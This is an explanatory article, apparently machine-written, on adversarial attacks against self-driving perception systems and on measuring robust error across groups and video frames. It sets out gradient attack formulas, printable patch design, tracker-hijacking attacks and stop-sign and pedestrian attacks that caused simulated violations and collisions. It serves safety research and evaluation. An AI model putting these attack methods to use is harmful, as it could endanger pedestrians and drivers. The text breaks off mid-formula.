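# Protecting groups of people and vulnerable inputs from adversarial attacks on perception systems

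## Adversarial attacks on perception models and how robust error is measured

A perception system is software that uses data from cameras and other sensors to describe a machine's surroundings, including objects such as pedestrians, stop signs and lane markings. Self-driving cars and face recognition depend on such systems. Researchers have known for more than a decade that deliberately altering an image can cause the neural network in a perception system to make mistakes, often with a change that a person would overlook. They usually measure resistance to these attacks with one average over all test images, which doesn't show which people or driving conditions the errors affect. Researchers who work on protecting groups therefore measure the error separately, for example for children, scenes at night or one particular second of video.

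### How a driving system turns camera images into steering and braking

Suppose a child steps off the kerb thirty metres ahead of a car. The car's camera produces a stream of images called frames. For each frame, a detector, usually a neural network, outputs a list of boxes, each with a class such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score. If the list has no box for the child, the detector has missed her; its miss rate is the share of real pedestrians it misses. A tracker links the boxes from one frame to the next and keeps a record of each object's position and speed, called a track. The track can bridge an occasional miss, within limits that depend on the tracker's thresholds. A prediction module extrapolates the track to estimate where the child will be over the next few seconds. The planner then chooses a trajectory, for instance to cruise, stop or change lane, and the controller converts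 it into steering, throttle and brake commands.

*SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a survey of attacks on self-driving software whose title stands for "systematization of knowledge", a survey format in security research, describes this modular design. The two remaining parts are localization and sensor fusion. Localization works out where the car is, often against a detailed map. Sensor fusion combines the camera's detections with those from radar and from lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Fusion matters to an attacker because an error in the camera image reaches later stages only if the other sensors do not override it.

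Industry use of end-to-end networks, which learn the whole path from sensor data to driving output, has grown since 2022, when Shen and colleagues wrote that companies mostly used modular designs and kept end-to-end networks for demonstrations. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) argues that end-to-end models are displacing modular pipelines as the dominant strategy, and cites products and plans from Tesla, Rivian and NVIDIA. The outline above still partly applies, because many end-to-end systems keep structured intermediate steps and train them together to improve the final plan, as *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes. UniAD, an influential example, still contains detection, tracking, mapping and prediction. OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system already in production, merges the steps further. *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks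 and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how its single network takes in camera images, detects lane lines and the vehicle ahead, and plans the control outputs.

Much of the evidence on how attacks spread through a car's driving system comes from the older, modular design. In a second *SoK*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) trace sensor errors from module to module but do not cover end-to-end driving. In an end-to-end system, a missed pedestrian may not show up as a missing entry in any list of objects, so a tester may have to look for the failure in the planned trajectory.

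### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a model gets it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that a hardly perceptible change to an image could make a deep network misclassify it. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the example of a network that correctly labels a photograph as a panda, then gives a different label to a second photograph that looks identical to the human eye.

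Such a change differs from ordinary noise because an attacker searches for it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, called these changes small but intentionally worst-case. Fog and glare also cause errors, but nobody designs them to defeat a particular network.

The search reuses the machinery of training. A network with parameters θ has a loss J(θ, x, y), a number that grows as its output for the image x moves away from the correct label y. Training holds the images fixed and changes θ to lower the loss. The attacker holds θ fixed and changes the image to raise it. In the simplest version, the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, the altered image is

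x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)).

For every pixel, the gradient ∇ₓJ gives the direction in which a small change raises the loss. The attack moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in that direction. A stronger method, projected gradient descent, takes many smaller steps and brings the image back within the permitted limit after each one.

Computing this gradient requires full knowledge of the network, called white-box access. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST, also describes black-box attacks, in which the attacker can only submit inputs and look at the outputs. The attacker can estimate the gradient from many queries, or build a substitute network and craft an attack on it to use against the real target. Attacks that fool the substitute often fool the target too, because different networks tend to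 learn similar boundaries between classes. An attack is targeted if the attacker wants one specific wrong output, and untargeted if any wrong output will do.

### Patches

Changing every pixel of an image is difficult on a street, since the attacker would need to get between the camera and the network. An adversarial patch avoids this problem. It is a printed or digital pattern that covers one region of the image and causes an error. The attacker can change the pixels in that region by any amount, so a patch is usually visible, but a passer-by may mistake it for a sticker or an advertisement. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) presented a method for making patches that an attacker can print and place in any scene. These patches cause a classifier to ignore the other items in view and output a class the attacker chose.

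A printed patch has to keep working as the car approaches and the light changes. Attackers therefore optimise the pattern over many simulated views at once, with different angles, distances and lighting, a technique called expectation over transformation. Chen and colleagues describe one such method, Robust Physical Perturbations. Its objective averages the attacker's loss over images of the object, for example a stop sign, under varying conditions. It also includes a mask that confines the pattern to the object's surface, a penalty that keeps the change small, and another that discourages colours a printer cannot reproduce.

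A patch can make a detector miss an object, report one that is not there, assign the wrong class or misplace the bounding box. Missed detections matter most for pedestrians. In video, an attacker can alter a few frames or all of them.

### Attacks at test time and attacks on the training data

All of these attacks alter the inputs to a network in use and leave the network itself unchanged. NIST calls them evasion attacks, and much of the research literature calls them test-time attacks. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the training data to change what the model learns. For example, an attacker might insert mislabeled images so that the trained model makes errors on unaltered inputs. Backdoor attacks combine the two stages. The attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later shows the same pattern to the trained model.

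Anyone who can print a patch and put it up in public can try a test-time attack, whereas a poisoning attacker needs access to the training data before training ends. The defences also differ, and the measure of error that follows covers only test-time attacks.

### Perturbation set, robust loss and average robust error

Measuring robustness starts with defining the perturbation set U(x), which contains every altered version of an input x that the attacker may use. One common choice is every image x + δ where δ has size at most ε under some measure of distance. For patch attacks, U(x) might contain every image made by pasting any pattern of a given size anywhere in x. A robustness figure is meaningful only with its perturbation set, since a model that withstands every change of size at most ε may fail completely against a patch.

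The robust loss of a model h on an input x with correct label y is 1 if h misclassifies any member of U(x), and 0 otherwise. Average robust error is the mean of this loss over all inputs, each counted equally. Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2024), in *Agnostic Multi-Robust Learning Using ERM*, write it as

E[ max over z in U(x) of 1(h(z) ≠ y) ].

The expression 1(h(z) ≠ y) equals 1 when the model gets the altered version z wrong and 0 when it gets z right. The maximum over all the altered versions of an input is 1 if the model gets even one of them wrong. The expectation E averages this maximum over inputs drawn from the population of interest or, in practice, over a test set. Robust accuracy is one minus this average.

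An invented example shows how taking the maximum changes the error count. A model must label each of five photographs "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian". All five show a pedestrian, and the model labels them correctly when they are unaltered. The attacker may put a sticker on the pedestrian's coat, put a sticker on a nearby litter bin, or add a faint pattern to the whole image.

| Image | Sticker on coat | Sticker on bin | Faint pattern | Robust loss |
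|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Child, daytime | right | right | right | 0 |
| 2. Child, daytime | wrong | right | right | 1 |
| 3. Adult, night | right | right | right | 0 |
| 4. Adult, night | right | wrong | right | 1 |
| 5. Adult, night, next frame after image 4 | right | right | wrong | 1 |

The model is wrong on 3 of the 15 altered images, or 20%. Its average robust error is 3 out of 5 original images, or 60%, because the errors fall on three different images and an attacker who knows the model will choose the sticker or pattern that works on each. If all three errors had fallen on the same image, the average robust error would have been 20%. Ahmadi and colleagues describe this as an asymmetry, since the attacker needs only one allowed version that succeeds while the defender must be right on all of them.

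A tester can try every alteration when there are only three, but real perturbation sets are far too large. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels, with three colour channels and 256 levels in each, has 256 to the power of 7,500 possible designs, a number more than 18,000 digits long. Testers therefore run a particular attack and count how often it succeeds. Every success proves an error, but a failed attack does not prove that the model is safe, since a better attack might have succeeded. Measured robust accuracy is thus normally an upper limit on the true value, and it should be reported with the name of the attack. Vassilev and colleagues warn that researchers have repeatedly published defences after testing them against weak attacks, and that stronger attacks have then broken those defences. They recommend adaptive attacks, which the tester designs for the specific defence. Some defences avoid the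 problem because their robustness can be proved. One is *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021), which covers parts of the image with masks so that checking a manageable number of cases accounts for all possible patches.

### Empirical risk minimisation and adversarial training

Most machine learning starts from empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which means choosing the model with the lowest average loss on the training data. If the loss counts errors, ERM picks the model in a given class that misclassifies the smallest share of the training examples. Ahmadi and colleagues treat ERM as an oracle, a procedure that takes in data and returns the best model in the class, however it does so. For neural networks, engineers approximate it by lowering a smooth loss in small steps. ERM does not account for an attacker. An engineer can add altered copies of each image to the training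 data and run ERM on the enlarged set, but ERM then counts each copy separately. In the table, it would count 3 errors in 15. It would give the same score to a model whose three errors all fell on one image, although that model's average robust error is only a third as large.

Adversarial training is training on attacked versions of the inputs. Chen and colleagues give the usual formula:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ],

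where f is the network and L its training loss. The training program takes a batch of images, runs an attack on each one against the network as it currently stands, and keeps the correct labels. It then adjusts θ to lower the loss on the attacked images and starts again with the next batch. The attack has to run anew each time because the changes that worked against the old parameters may no longer work against the new ones. Stronger attacks in training generally produce a more resistant network. The price, according to Vassilev and colleagues, is a good deal of extra computation and usually some accuracy on unaltered images. The formula also still begins its inner part with E, an average over all inputs, so a low value leaves open where the remaining errors are.

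### Groups and worst-group robust error

A group is any named subset of inputs. It can be the images of people who share a trait, such as children, the scenes from one driving condition, such as night, or a run of neighbouring frames. For example, one second of video from a camera that records thirty frames a second is a group of thirty images. Groups can overlap, so a frame that shows a child at night can belong to the groups for children, night scenes and that second of video.

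For each group one can compute the average robust error over its members alone. Worst-group robust error is the highest of these values:

max over groups G of E[ max over z in U(x) of 1(h(z) ≠ y), given that x is in G ].

The two maxima correspond to two choices open to an attacker. The inner one selects the alteration that works on a given image, and the outer one selects the group on which attacks succeed most often. In the table, the children (images 1 and 2) have a robust error of 50%, and the night scenes (images 3 to 5) have 67%. If images 4 and 5 stand in for the one second of video, that group has a robust error of 100%, so the model's worst-group robust error is 100% while its average is 60%. A group of two images counts as much in the outer maximum as a group of two million. The result also depends on which groups somebody has named. Without the video group, the worst-group robust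 error would be 67% for the same model and attacks.

The formula needs only a list of which inputs belong to which group, so the calculation is the same for images of children as for thirty consecutive frames. If the highest value across groups is low, an attacker cannot find a listed group of people on whom attacks usually succeed, or a listed stretch of a drive in which they succeed frame after frame. Ahmadi and colleagues give these two protections as their reasons for studying this highest value.

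## How a low average error hides a concentrated failure

Ahmadi and colleagues use a self-driving car to explain why the distribution of errors matters. Suppose an attacker tries to alter individual frames of the car's camera video, and the average robust error is 1%. The car may cope if the frames on which attacks succeed are scattered over the whole drive, but the same 1% could be very dangerous if those frames are consecutive.

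### Two drives with the same average error

A ten-minute drive at 30 frames a second produces 18,000 frames, so an average robust error of 1% means attacks can succeed on 180 of them. Suppose the attacker exploits all 180, and each success hides whatever is in front of the car.

If the errors are spread evenly, one occurs every hundred frames. Each lasts 33 milliseconds, during which a car at 50 km/h moves less than half a metre, and the tracker can usually fill in the missing detection. If the errors are consecutive, they last 6 seconds, and the car travels about 83 metres without detecting anything ahead.

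| | Errors spread evenly | Errors in one block |
|---|---|---|
| Frames with an error | 180 of 18,000 | 180 of 18,000 |
| Average robust error | 1% | 1% |
| Longest unbroken failure | 33 milliseconds | 6 seconds |
| Distance covered in that time at 50 km/h | 0.46 metres | 83 metres |
| Robust error in the worst one-second window | about 3% | 100% |

The last row is the worst-group robust error when every run of thirty consecutive frames counts as a group. Taking the maximum over groups is essential, because cutting the drive into 600 one-second windows and averaging their errors would again give 1% in both columns.

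The 100% is still an upper bound on what some attackers can do. Robust loss allows a different alteration for each frame, which is possible for an attacker who has broken into the camera feed. A sticker on a stop sign stays the same across frames, so it may fail on some frames where a new alteration would succeed.

### How high a group's error can go

The same problem arises for any group, whether it consists of frames or of people. Let e be the average robust error, p the group's share of the data and e_G the robust error inside the group. The average is then a weighted sum:

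e = p · e_G + (1 − p) · e_rest.

The error on the rest of the data, e_rest, cannot be negative, so p · e_G is at most e. An error rate also cannot exceed 100%, which gives

e_G ≤ min(1, e/p).

If the average error is 1% and a group makes up 2% of the data, the group's error can be as high as 50%. Among 10,000 images, 200 belong to the group and 100 have an error, and all 100 errors may fall on those 200 images. A group that makes up half of the data can have an error of at most 2%. If a group's share is 1% or less, every image in it could have an error without raising the average above 1%.

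Short stretches of video are tiny groups by this measure, since one second is only 0.17% of a ten-minute drive. The average robust error can guarantee that no second has more than 10% errors only if it is at most about 0.017%, or three frames in 18,000. In an hour-long test, the limit is still three frames, but out of 108,000. The same average therefore guarantees less about any particular second when the test drive is longer.

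The bound is the worst case, and a real model may be far from it, but ordinary training by empirical risk minimization (ERM) does little to keep it away. Suppose the group with a 2% share has an error of 50%. Removing all of that group's errors would lower the average by one percentage point, and so would removing about one point of error from everyone else. The two improvements count equally in ERM. Ahmadi and colleagues warn that plain ERM can therefore concentrate the robust loss on a few groups. Small groups remain hard to protect even with their proposed training algorithm, because its guarantee for new data includes an error term divided by the group's share.

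Someone also has to know which groups to check, and disadvantaged groups are hard to list in advance when several traits combine. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) addresses this with a method that estimates the worst performance over all subpopulations of a given size, and the smallest size above which every subpopulation performs acceptably. The subpopulations must be definable by chosen attributes. Without this restriction, the worst subset containing a fraction p of the inputs would include as many errors as could fit, and its error rate would be min(1, e/p), where e is the average error.

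### Why neighbouring frames fail together

At a 1% error rate, a six-second failure would be extremely unlikely if each frame failed independently. Three given frames in a row would all fail one time in a million, and the chance of even one such run anywhere in the ten-minute drive would be below 2%. For the 180 frames in a given six seconds, the probability that all would fail is 1 in 10^360.

The calculation is correct, but it assumes that the detector's errors on different frames are independent, which is a bad assumption for video. Neighbouring frames show the same pedestrian in nearly the same pose and light. If someone has put up an adversarial patch, it appears in all of those frames too. Whatever made the detector fail on one frame is probably still present in the next, 33 milliseconds later.

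In *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019) collected data that show how far errors cluster in ordinary video, without an attacker. From each of 3,139 videos they took one frame and up to ten frames on either side, about 0.3 seconds each way. Human reviewers removed frames that looked noticeably different from the central one, which left a median of 20 similar frames per video. The researchers scored each clip by its worst frame, so one mistake made the whole clip wrong. This score has the same form as robust loss, with neighbouring frames in place of the attacker's altered images.

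On the first of the two datasets, the best network labelled 84.8% of the central frames correctly. When each clip was scored by its worst frame, accuracy fell to 70.2%. If errors were independent across frames, it would have fallen to about 4%, since 0.848 to the power of 20 is 0.037. On the other dataset, accuracy fell from 92.9% to 84.7%, but independent errors would have reduced it to about 23%.

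Shankar and colleagues emphasise the drop itself, because it means classifiers change their answers between images that look almost identical to a person. The errors were also unevenly spread, with all of those in the first dataset occurring in about 30% of its clips. If the central frames are typical, the network got roughly half of the frames in those clips wrong, against 15% overall. Adversarial training against small pixel changes improved on networks of similar accuracy by only about 3 points.

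Persistent misses also occur in driving data. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (Motro and Ghosh, 2019) describes a car in the KITTI driving dataset that a lidar-based detector misses for three time steps, probably because the car is distant and dark surfaces absorb the laser light. If the tracker treats each miss as an independent event with a probability of 5%, three misses in a row have a probability of only 1 in 8,000 when the car is there. A tracker that was 99.9% confident in the car's existence before the gap would therefore be only 11% confident after it. If the tracker's model allows for an object to stay undetectable for a while, its confidence after the same three misses is 87.5%.

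A two-state Markov chain is a simple way to describe such persistence. In each frame the object is either detected or missed, and the probability of a miss depends on whether the object was missed in the previous frame. Let a be the probability that a missed object is missed again in the next frame. The average gap then lasts 1/(1 − a) frames. If misses are independent, an overall miss rate of 1% gives a = 0.01 and gaps of about one frame. The same miss rate is compatible with a = 0.9 and gaps of ten frames, or with a = 0.99 and gaps of a hundred frames, which is more than three seconds. In *PEM*, Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023) fitted chains of this kind to nuScenes, another driving dataset, with separate values for different positions around the car and different degrees of occlusion. The dataset is annotated only twice a second, so it contains little information about gaps shorter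 than half a second.

Safety engineers need a way to relate errors in single frames to errors across sequences. *The missing link* (2021) develops a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, for a perception component that works on one frame at a time. One hazard it considers is a series of position errors that leads to a wrong speed estimate for an oncoming vehicle and then to a dangerous left turn. The safety case bounds the probability of this series with a formula based on patterns of single-frame errors. The formula can change with driving conditions, because they can affect how the probability of the series relates to the probabilities of single-frame errors.

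All of this evidence concerns natural errors. A printed patch should produce at least some clustering of its own, because attackers optimise it to work across many distances and angles. The amount of clustering has to be measured for each attack.

### Average precision and average delay

Standard detector scores ignore the order of the frames. They start from intersection over union (IoU), the area where a reported box overlaps the true box divided by the total area the two boxes cover. A detection counts as correct if its IoU exceeds a threshold, often 0.5. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Average precision (AP) averages precision over different levels of recall, and mean average precision (mAP) averages AP over the object classes.

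Mao, Yang and Dally (2019) point out in *A Delay Metric for Video Object Detection* that a detector gets the same mAP whether it finds an object only in the second half of its appearance or in every other frame. Their alternative, average delay, measures how many frames pass between an object's first appearance and its first detection.

A detector could get a delay of zero by reporting objects everywhere, so the comparison has to hold false alarms constant. Mao and colleagues set the confidence threshold to produce a fixed number of false alarms per real object, and repeat the measurement at six levels from 0.1 to 3.2. At each level they cap every delay at 30 frames and take the mean, D. They convert it to 1/(D + 1), which would be the chance of detection per frame if that chance were constant. Finally they average the six values and convert the result back into frames:

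average delay = 1 / (mean of 1/(D + 1)) − 1.

The conversion gives more weight to short delays, on the reasoning that waiting one frame instead of none matters more than waiting 15 instead of 14. An earlier version by Mao, Kong and Dally (2018), in *CaTDet*, held precision constant instead of false alarms, so a detector could lower its measured delay by becoming more confident about objects it had already been following for some time.

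Most clips in ImageNet VID, a large collection of annotated videos, show the same objects from the first frame to the last, so they can't be used to time a detector's reaction to a new object. Mao and colleagues therefore selected 120 of the 555 validation clips, each with at least one object that enters after the first frame. They counted an object's return as a new appearance if it had been gone for more than ten frames. The clips show animals as well as vehicles, so the results apply to video detectors in general, not specifically to driving systems.

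| Comparison | mAP | Average delay in frames |
|---|---|---|
| R-FCN, a frame-by-frame detector, before and after deleting the first five detections of every object | 0.64 → 0.63 | 9.0 → 13.8 |
| R-FCN alone, and with features combined across frames | 0.642 → 0.675 | 9.0 → 10.2 |
| Faster R-CNN alone, and inside the cheaper CaTDet system | 0.561 → 0.555 | 8.2 → 9.2 |

The deletion test is artificial, but it isolates the problem. It increased the delay by half while lowering mAP by one hundredth. In the second row, combining frames improved mAP but delayed the first detection. Combining frames steadies the detector's output, but confidence in a new object then builds up slowly.

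Differences of about one frame are small, about half a metre of travel at 50 km/h and 30 frames a second. The longest delays are more worrying. If the chance of detection were constant and independent from frame to frame, 0.4% of objects would have gone undetected by Faster R-CNN for more than 100 frames, but 3.6% did. For R-FCN, the expected share was 5.3% and the actual share was 10.2%. The examples of these long delays that Mao and colleagues show are objects that are blurred, partly hidden or very low in resolution. A system for recognising roadworks in *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* (2026) shows a similar pattern. The median timing error of its speed advisory was 39 frames, but a few very long errors raised the mean to 81.

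Average delay hides much of this tail because its 30-frame cap makes a delay of 300 frames count the same as one of 31. It also measures only the time to the first detection, so a detector that found a pedestrian at once and then lost her for six seconds would have a delay of zero.

### Newer ways to measure failures over time

*Real-time Object Detection and Associated Hardware Accelerators Targeting Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a review, still names mAP and IoU, which score single frames, as the standard accuracy metrics, and recommends more attention to recall for pedestrians. It lists processing speed separately.

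Streaming average precision (sAP) measures accuracy and speed together. *CorrDiff* (2025) describes it as comparing the true positions at each moment with the prediction available by then, which may come from an older frame. *Bend the Clock* (2026) applies sAP to event cameras, which record changes in brightness instead of full images. A delay of 33 milliseconds lowered one detector's score from 47.39 to 43.17. On recordings of tiny, fast birds and insects, the same detector scored 38.41 without the delay, while no existing detector exceeded 2.25 with it. Delay therefore lowers scores far more for some kinds of object than for others. But sAP is an average over frames, so it can hide a long failure as easily as mAP can.

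Other metrics compare adjacent frames. *OMR* (2024), a paper on lane detection, classifies each pair of neighbouring frames as stable if the detector finds the lane in both, flickering if it finds the lane in only one, and missing if it finds the lane in neither. In the ten-minute drive, with one lane line always in view, 180 evenly spaced misses would give 360 flickering pairs and no missing ones, while a single block of 180 misses would give 2 flickering pairs and 179 missing ones. The missing rate separates these two drives, but it does not distinguish one long block from many short ones.

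*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) measures how often a system changes its label for the same traffic sign from one observation to the next. This flip rate is useful for detecting flicker but would miss a steady attack. If a patch made the system label a stop sign as a speed limit sign in every frame, the flip rate would be zero.

The most direct measure of a concentrated failure is the longest run of consecutive missed detections for each object. *Following the Flow* (2026) reports this for small objects seen by event cameras, as a share of the time the object is present. Driving also requires the length in seconds. At 30 frames per second, a car with a 180-frame gap fails to detect the object for six seconds, whether the gap is 1% of a ten-minute track or 90% of a 200-frame track.

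Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, had already tested in simulation whether the length of gaps in detection affects safety. They ran Apollo, an open-source driving system, behind another vehicle on a straight road and removed that vehicle from the list of detected objects for random intervals. More frequent detection reduced collisions only until the system detected the vehicle about 75% of the time. The length of the longest gap had a much stronger effect, and with short gaps the car could avoid a collision even when the overall detection rate was low.

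Scattered failures were dangerous in a different scenario, in which a pedestrian crossed the road. The detector found him in every frame, but the tracker repeatedly failed to link him to his earlier positions and treated him as a new object. As the chance of this failure approached one in two, the system could no longer estimate his speed or predict his path, and it did not brake.

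## From missed frames to a wrong driving decision

A car can fail to brake for a pedestrian it detects in every frame, as in the crossing simulation by Piazzoni and colleagues. It can also stop as usual for a stop sign that its detector misses in most frames of the approach. Whether an error in one frame affects braking depends largely on how the tracker creates and deletes tracks, and on how far the car is from the point where it has to start braking.

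### How a tracker creates and deletes tracks

Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, describe the most common kind of tracker. It repeats the same steps for every frame:

1. A Kalman filter, a standard method for combining a motion model with noisy measurements, predicts where each tracked object should be in the new frame.
2. The tracker compares the predicted boxes with the detected ones, usually by intersection over union, and pairs them so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. A detection too far from every prediction stays unpaired.
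3. The filter moves each paired track towards its detection and adjusts the velocity.
4. An unpaired detection may be a new object. The tracker creates a track for it only after H consecutive frames with a detection.
5. A track without a detection continues along its predicted path. The tracker deletes it after R consecutive frames without a match.

H keeps brief false alarms away from the planner, and R bridges brief misses. Jia and colleagues use recommended settings of 0.2 seconds for H and 2 seconds for R, or H = 6 and R = 60 at 30 frames a second. Deployed software often reacts faster. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) lists H = 4 and R = 6 for Baidu's Apollo, and H = 3 and R = 5 for Autoware, another open-source driving system. A large R such as 60 also keeps an object's track for two seconds after the object is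 gone, and the car may brake for it.

### How many misses it takes

Suppose the detector misses an object with probability m in each frame, independently of the other frames. The chance that it misses the object in R given frames in a row is m^R. For R = 60, this chance is about 30% when m is 98% and less than one in a billion when m is 70%.

A new object is in a much weaker position, because it needs H detections in a row before it has a track at all. If p = 1 − m is the chance of a detection, the average wait for H consecutive detections is

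(1 − p^H) / ((1 − p) · p^H) frames.

| Miss rate | Average wait for a new track, H = 6 | Chance of 60 misses in 60 frames | Chance of 5 misses in 5 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 frames | 10⁻⁶⁰ | 0.001% |
| 50% | 126 frames (4 seconds) | about 10⁻¹⁸ | 3% |
| 70% | 1,958 frames (65 seconds) | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 17% |
| 98% | about 17 years | 30% | 90% |

With H = 6 and R = 60, a miss rate of 70% would almost never remove an existing track, but it would leave a new object without a track for more than a minute on average. The effect of the misses therefore depends heavily on whether they begin before the system has created a track, as they could for a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van.

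Jia and colleagues say that hiding an object from the tracker takes a success rate above 98%. This figure is 59 divided by 60. If an attack fails on one frame in every 60, the tracker restarts its count of missed frames each time and keeps the track. The figure is not the rate at which deletion becomes likely, and it is a poor guide when misses cluster. If a detector that misses an object has a 99% chance of missing it again in the next frame, about 55% of its gaps last 60 frames or more, even if it misses only 1% of frames overall. It would lose existing tracks far more often than a detector that misses 70% of frames independently.

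### Attacks that mislead the tracker

Because a tracker uses detections to correct its estimate of an object's motion, an attacker can mislead it with a few false detections instead of hiding the object for two seconds. Jia and colleagues altered a small area of the image so that, for a few frames, the detected box of a vehicle disappeared and a similar box appeared slightly to one side. The shifted box was close enough for the tracker to match it to the vehicle's track, so the filter estimated a false sideways velocity. By the time the attack ended, the track had drifted so far that the correct detections no longer matched it.

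Two errors then persist without any further attack. The old track continues along its false path for up to R frames, and the real vehicle has no track until the detector finds it H times in a row. A parked car can appear to cut into the lane for two seconds, which could trigger an emergency stop. A car ahead can disappear for 0.2 seconds, during which a vehicle at 50 km/h travels 2.8 metres.

Jia and colleagues tested this on 20 clips hand-picked from 100 random clips in a driving dataset. Ten showed parked cars that the attack was meant to move into the road, and ten showed cars ahead that it was meant to move out of the way. Attacking three frames misled the tracker almost every time. An attack that only erased the detection succeeded at most 25% of the time unless it covered all R frames. Attacking a single frame misled the tracker in 30% or 50% of cases, depending on how much weight the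 filter gave new detections relative to its own prediction.

The attack succeeds when the vehicle's detections no longer match any existing track. The test involved no driving, real or simulated, and the attack altered recorded video rather than a physical object. Still, three frames would barely change an average over a whole drive.

Trackers for pedestrians have a similar weakness. *Tracklet-Switch Adversarial Attack against Pedestrian Multi-Object Tracking Trackers* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that makes two people whose paths cross exchange tracks, so that each person's record continues with the other. It worked more than 95% of the time with four attacked frames on average, while attacks that hid people struggled to reach 90% even with 20. One of the two trackers tested also compares people's appearance, so the weakness is not limited to trackers that match by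 position alone. Against the other tracker, ByteTrack, the method of Jia and colleagues did much worse than the track-switching attack, particularly in crowds, and its near-perfect result on 20 clips may not carry over to newer trackers. Lin and colleagues measured whether identities were switched, not how a car would respond. Both people still have a track after the exchange, so the danger depends on what the car predicts from the mixed-up histories.

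### Stop-sign attacks on a complete driving system

Wang and colleagues tested whether published attacks on stop signs would make a car run the sign. They printed attacked signs at full size and filmed them with a moving camera at distances of 4 to 45 metres. They then measured how often each of four detectors found the sign in each of nine distance ranges. They put these detection rates into a driving simulator with a tracker, a planner from Apollo and speed control from OpenPilot. The simulated car approached the sign ten times each at 25, 30 and 35 mph (40 to 56 km/h).

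The most effective attack hid the sign in 71.2% of frames, but no attack caused a violation. In every case, the system had started tracking the sign before the car reached the point where it had to brake. A car at 30 mph needs about 15 metres to stop. For example, one attack on the YOLOv3 detector hid the sign in most frames beyond 20 metres, but the detector still found it 90.4% of the time between 15 and 20 metres.

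The 71.2% miss rate also overstates the attack's effect. It is an average over nine distance ranges, and the attacked detector, YOLOv2, never found the unaltered sign beyond 20 metres either. Averaging the published rates for the unaltered sign the same way gives a miss rate of 66.4%, so the attack added less than five percentage points. Between 10 and 20 metres, the detector found the attacked sign slightly more often than the unaltered one.

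Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks around the whole driving system. They accounted for how large a sign appears during a real approach and concentrated on what they call the system-critical range. It runs from the point where an unaltered sign first becomes detectable to the minimum braking distance. Closer than that, the car cannot stop in time even if it detects the sign.

| Attacked detector | Frames hidden, whole approach | Frames hidden, critical range | Violations at 25 mph | At 30 mph | At 35 mph |
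|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 71.2% → 87.8% | 33.1% → 84.6% | 0% → 100% | – | – |
| YOLOv3 | 53.3% → 70.4% | 33.8% → 65.6% | 0% → 40% | 0% → 100% | – |
| YOLOv5 | 41.0% → 62.3% | 26.6% → 57.4% | 0% → 10% | 0% → 80% | 0% → 100% |

The table compares the original attacks with the redesigned ones. It leaves out speeds at which the system did not reliably stop for an unaltered sign. On average, violations rose by around 70 percentage points. The share of hidden frames over the whole approach rose by only about 18 points, but in the critical range it more than doubled.

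The redesigned attacks probably worked by preventing a track from forming rather than by outlasting an existing one. At 35 mph, the attack on YOLOv5 hid the sign in 93% to 100% of frames between 20 and 45 metres. At that rate, the chance of detecting the sign in four given frames in a row is at most about 2 in 100,000, so the system is very unlikely to satisfy H, and R matters only once it has.

The simulation dropped detections at random within each distance range, so a miss in one frame did not make a miss in the next more likely. Real misses cluster, which makes both the gaps and the runs of detections longer. The tracker is more likely to delete an existing track during a long gap, and more likely to create one during a long run of detections. The zero for the original attacks may therefore be too low, and the 100% for some of the redesigned ones too high.

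The zero result also depends on the tracker's settings. Wang and colleagues varied H, R and the braking force for the attack on YOLOv5 at 35 mph. Under gentle braking, the original attack caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's settings and 50% with Autoware's. It averaged 18% across all six combinations, compared with 98% for the redesigned attack.

The reassuring result for stop signs did not extend to pedestrians. When the pedestrian wore a patterned T-shirt, the car hit them in 47% of runs with the original attack and 82% with the redesigned one. The original attack's collision rate rose from 7% at 25 mph to 80% at 35 mph. The published comparison gives no collision rate for a pedestrian in ordinary clothes, so it is unclear how many of these collisions the pattern caused.

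### Success over consecutive frames

A tester can measure an attack's best success rate over n consecutive frames instead of its longest run of misses. The tester slides a window of n frames along the video, calculates the share of frames in each window where the attack succeeds, and keeps the highest value. With n = 60, a block of 180 missed frames scores 100%, while 180 misses spread evenly over a ten-minute drive score about 2%.

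Shen and colleagues, who credit the measure to Zhao and colleagues, used it with n = 50 in an earlier test of three stop-sign attacks. Their simulated system ran at 20 frames a second with H = 4 and R = 40, and they varied speed, light and weather. One attack scored between 97% and 100% in every scenario, but the car ran the stop sign only at 10 mph and always stopped at 15 to 30 mph. The other two attacks never made the car run the sign, although both scored 100% at 10 mph.

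If R is 40, a run of 50 hidden frames should delete any track. But the score doesn't show when the run occurs, which may be before the car has a track of the sign or after the car has stopped.

A rough calculation shows why low speed helps the attacker. For the tracker to delete an existing track before the car starts to brake, the sign has to stay hidden without interruption from a distance of at least

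v² / (2a) + v · R / f,

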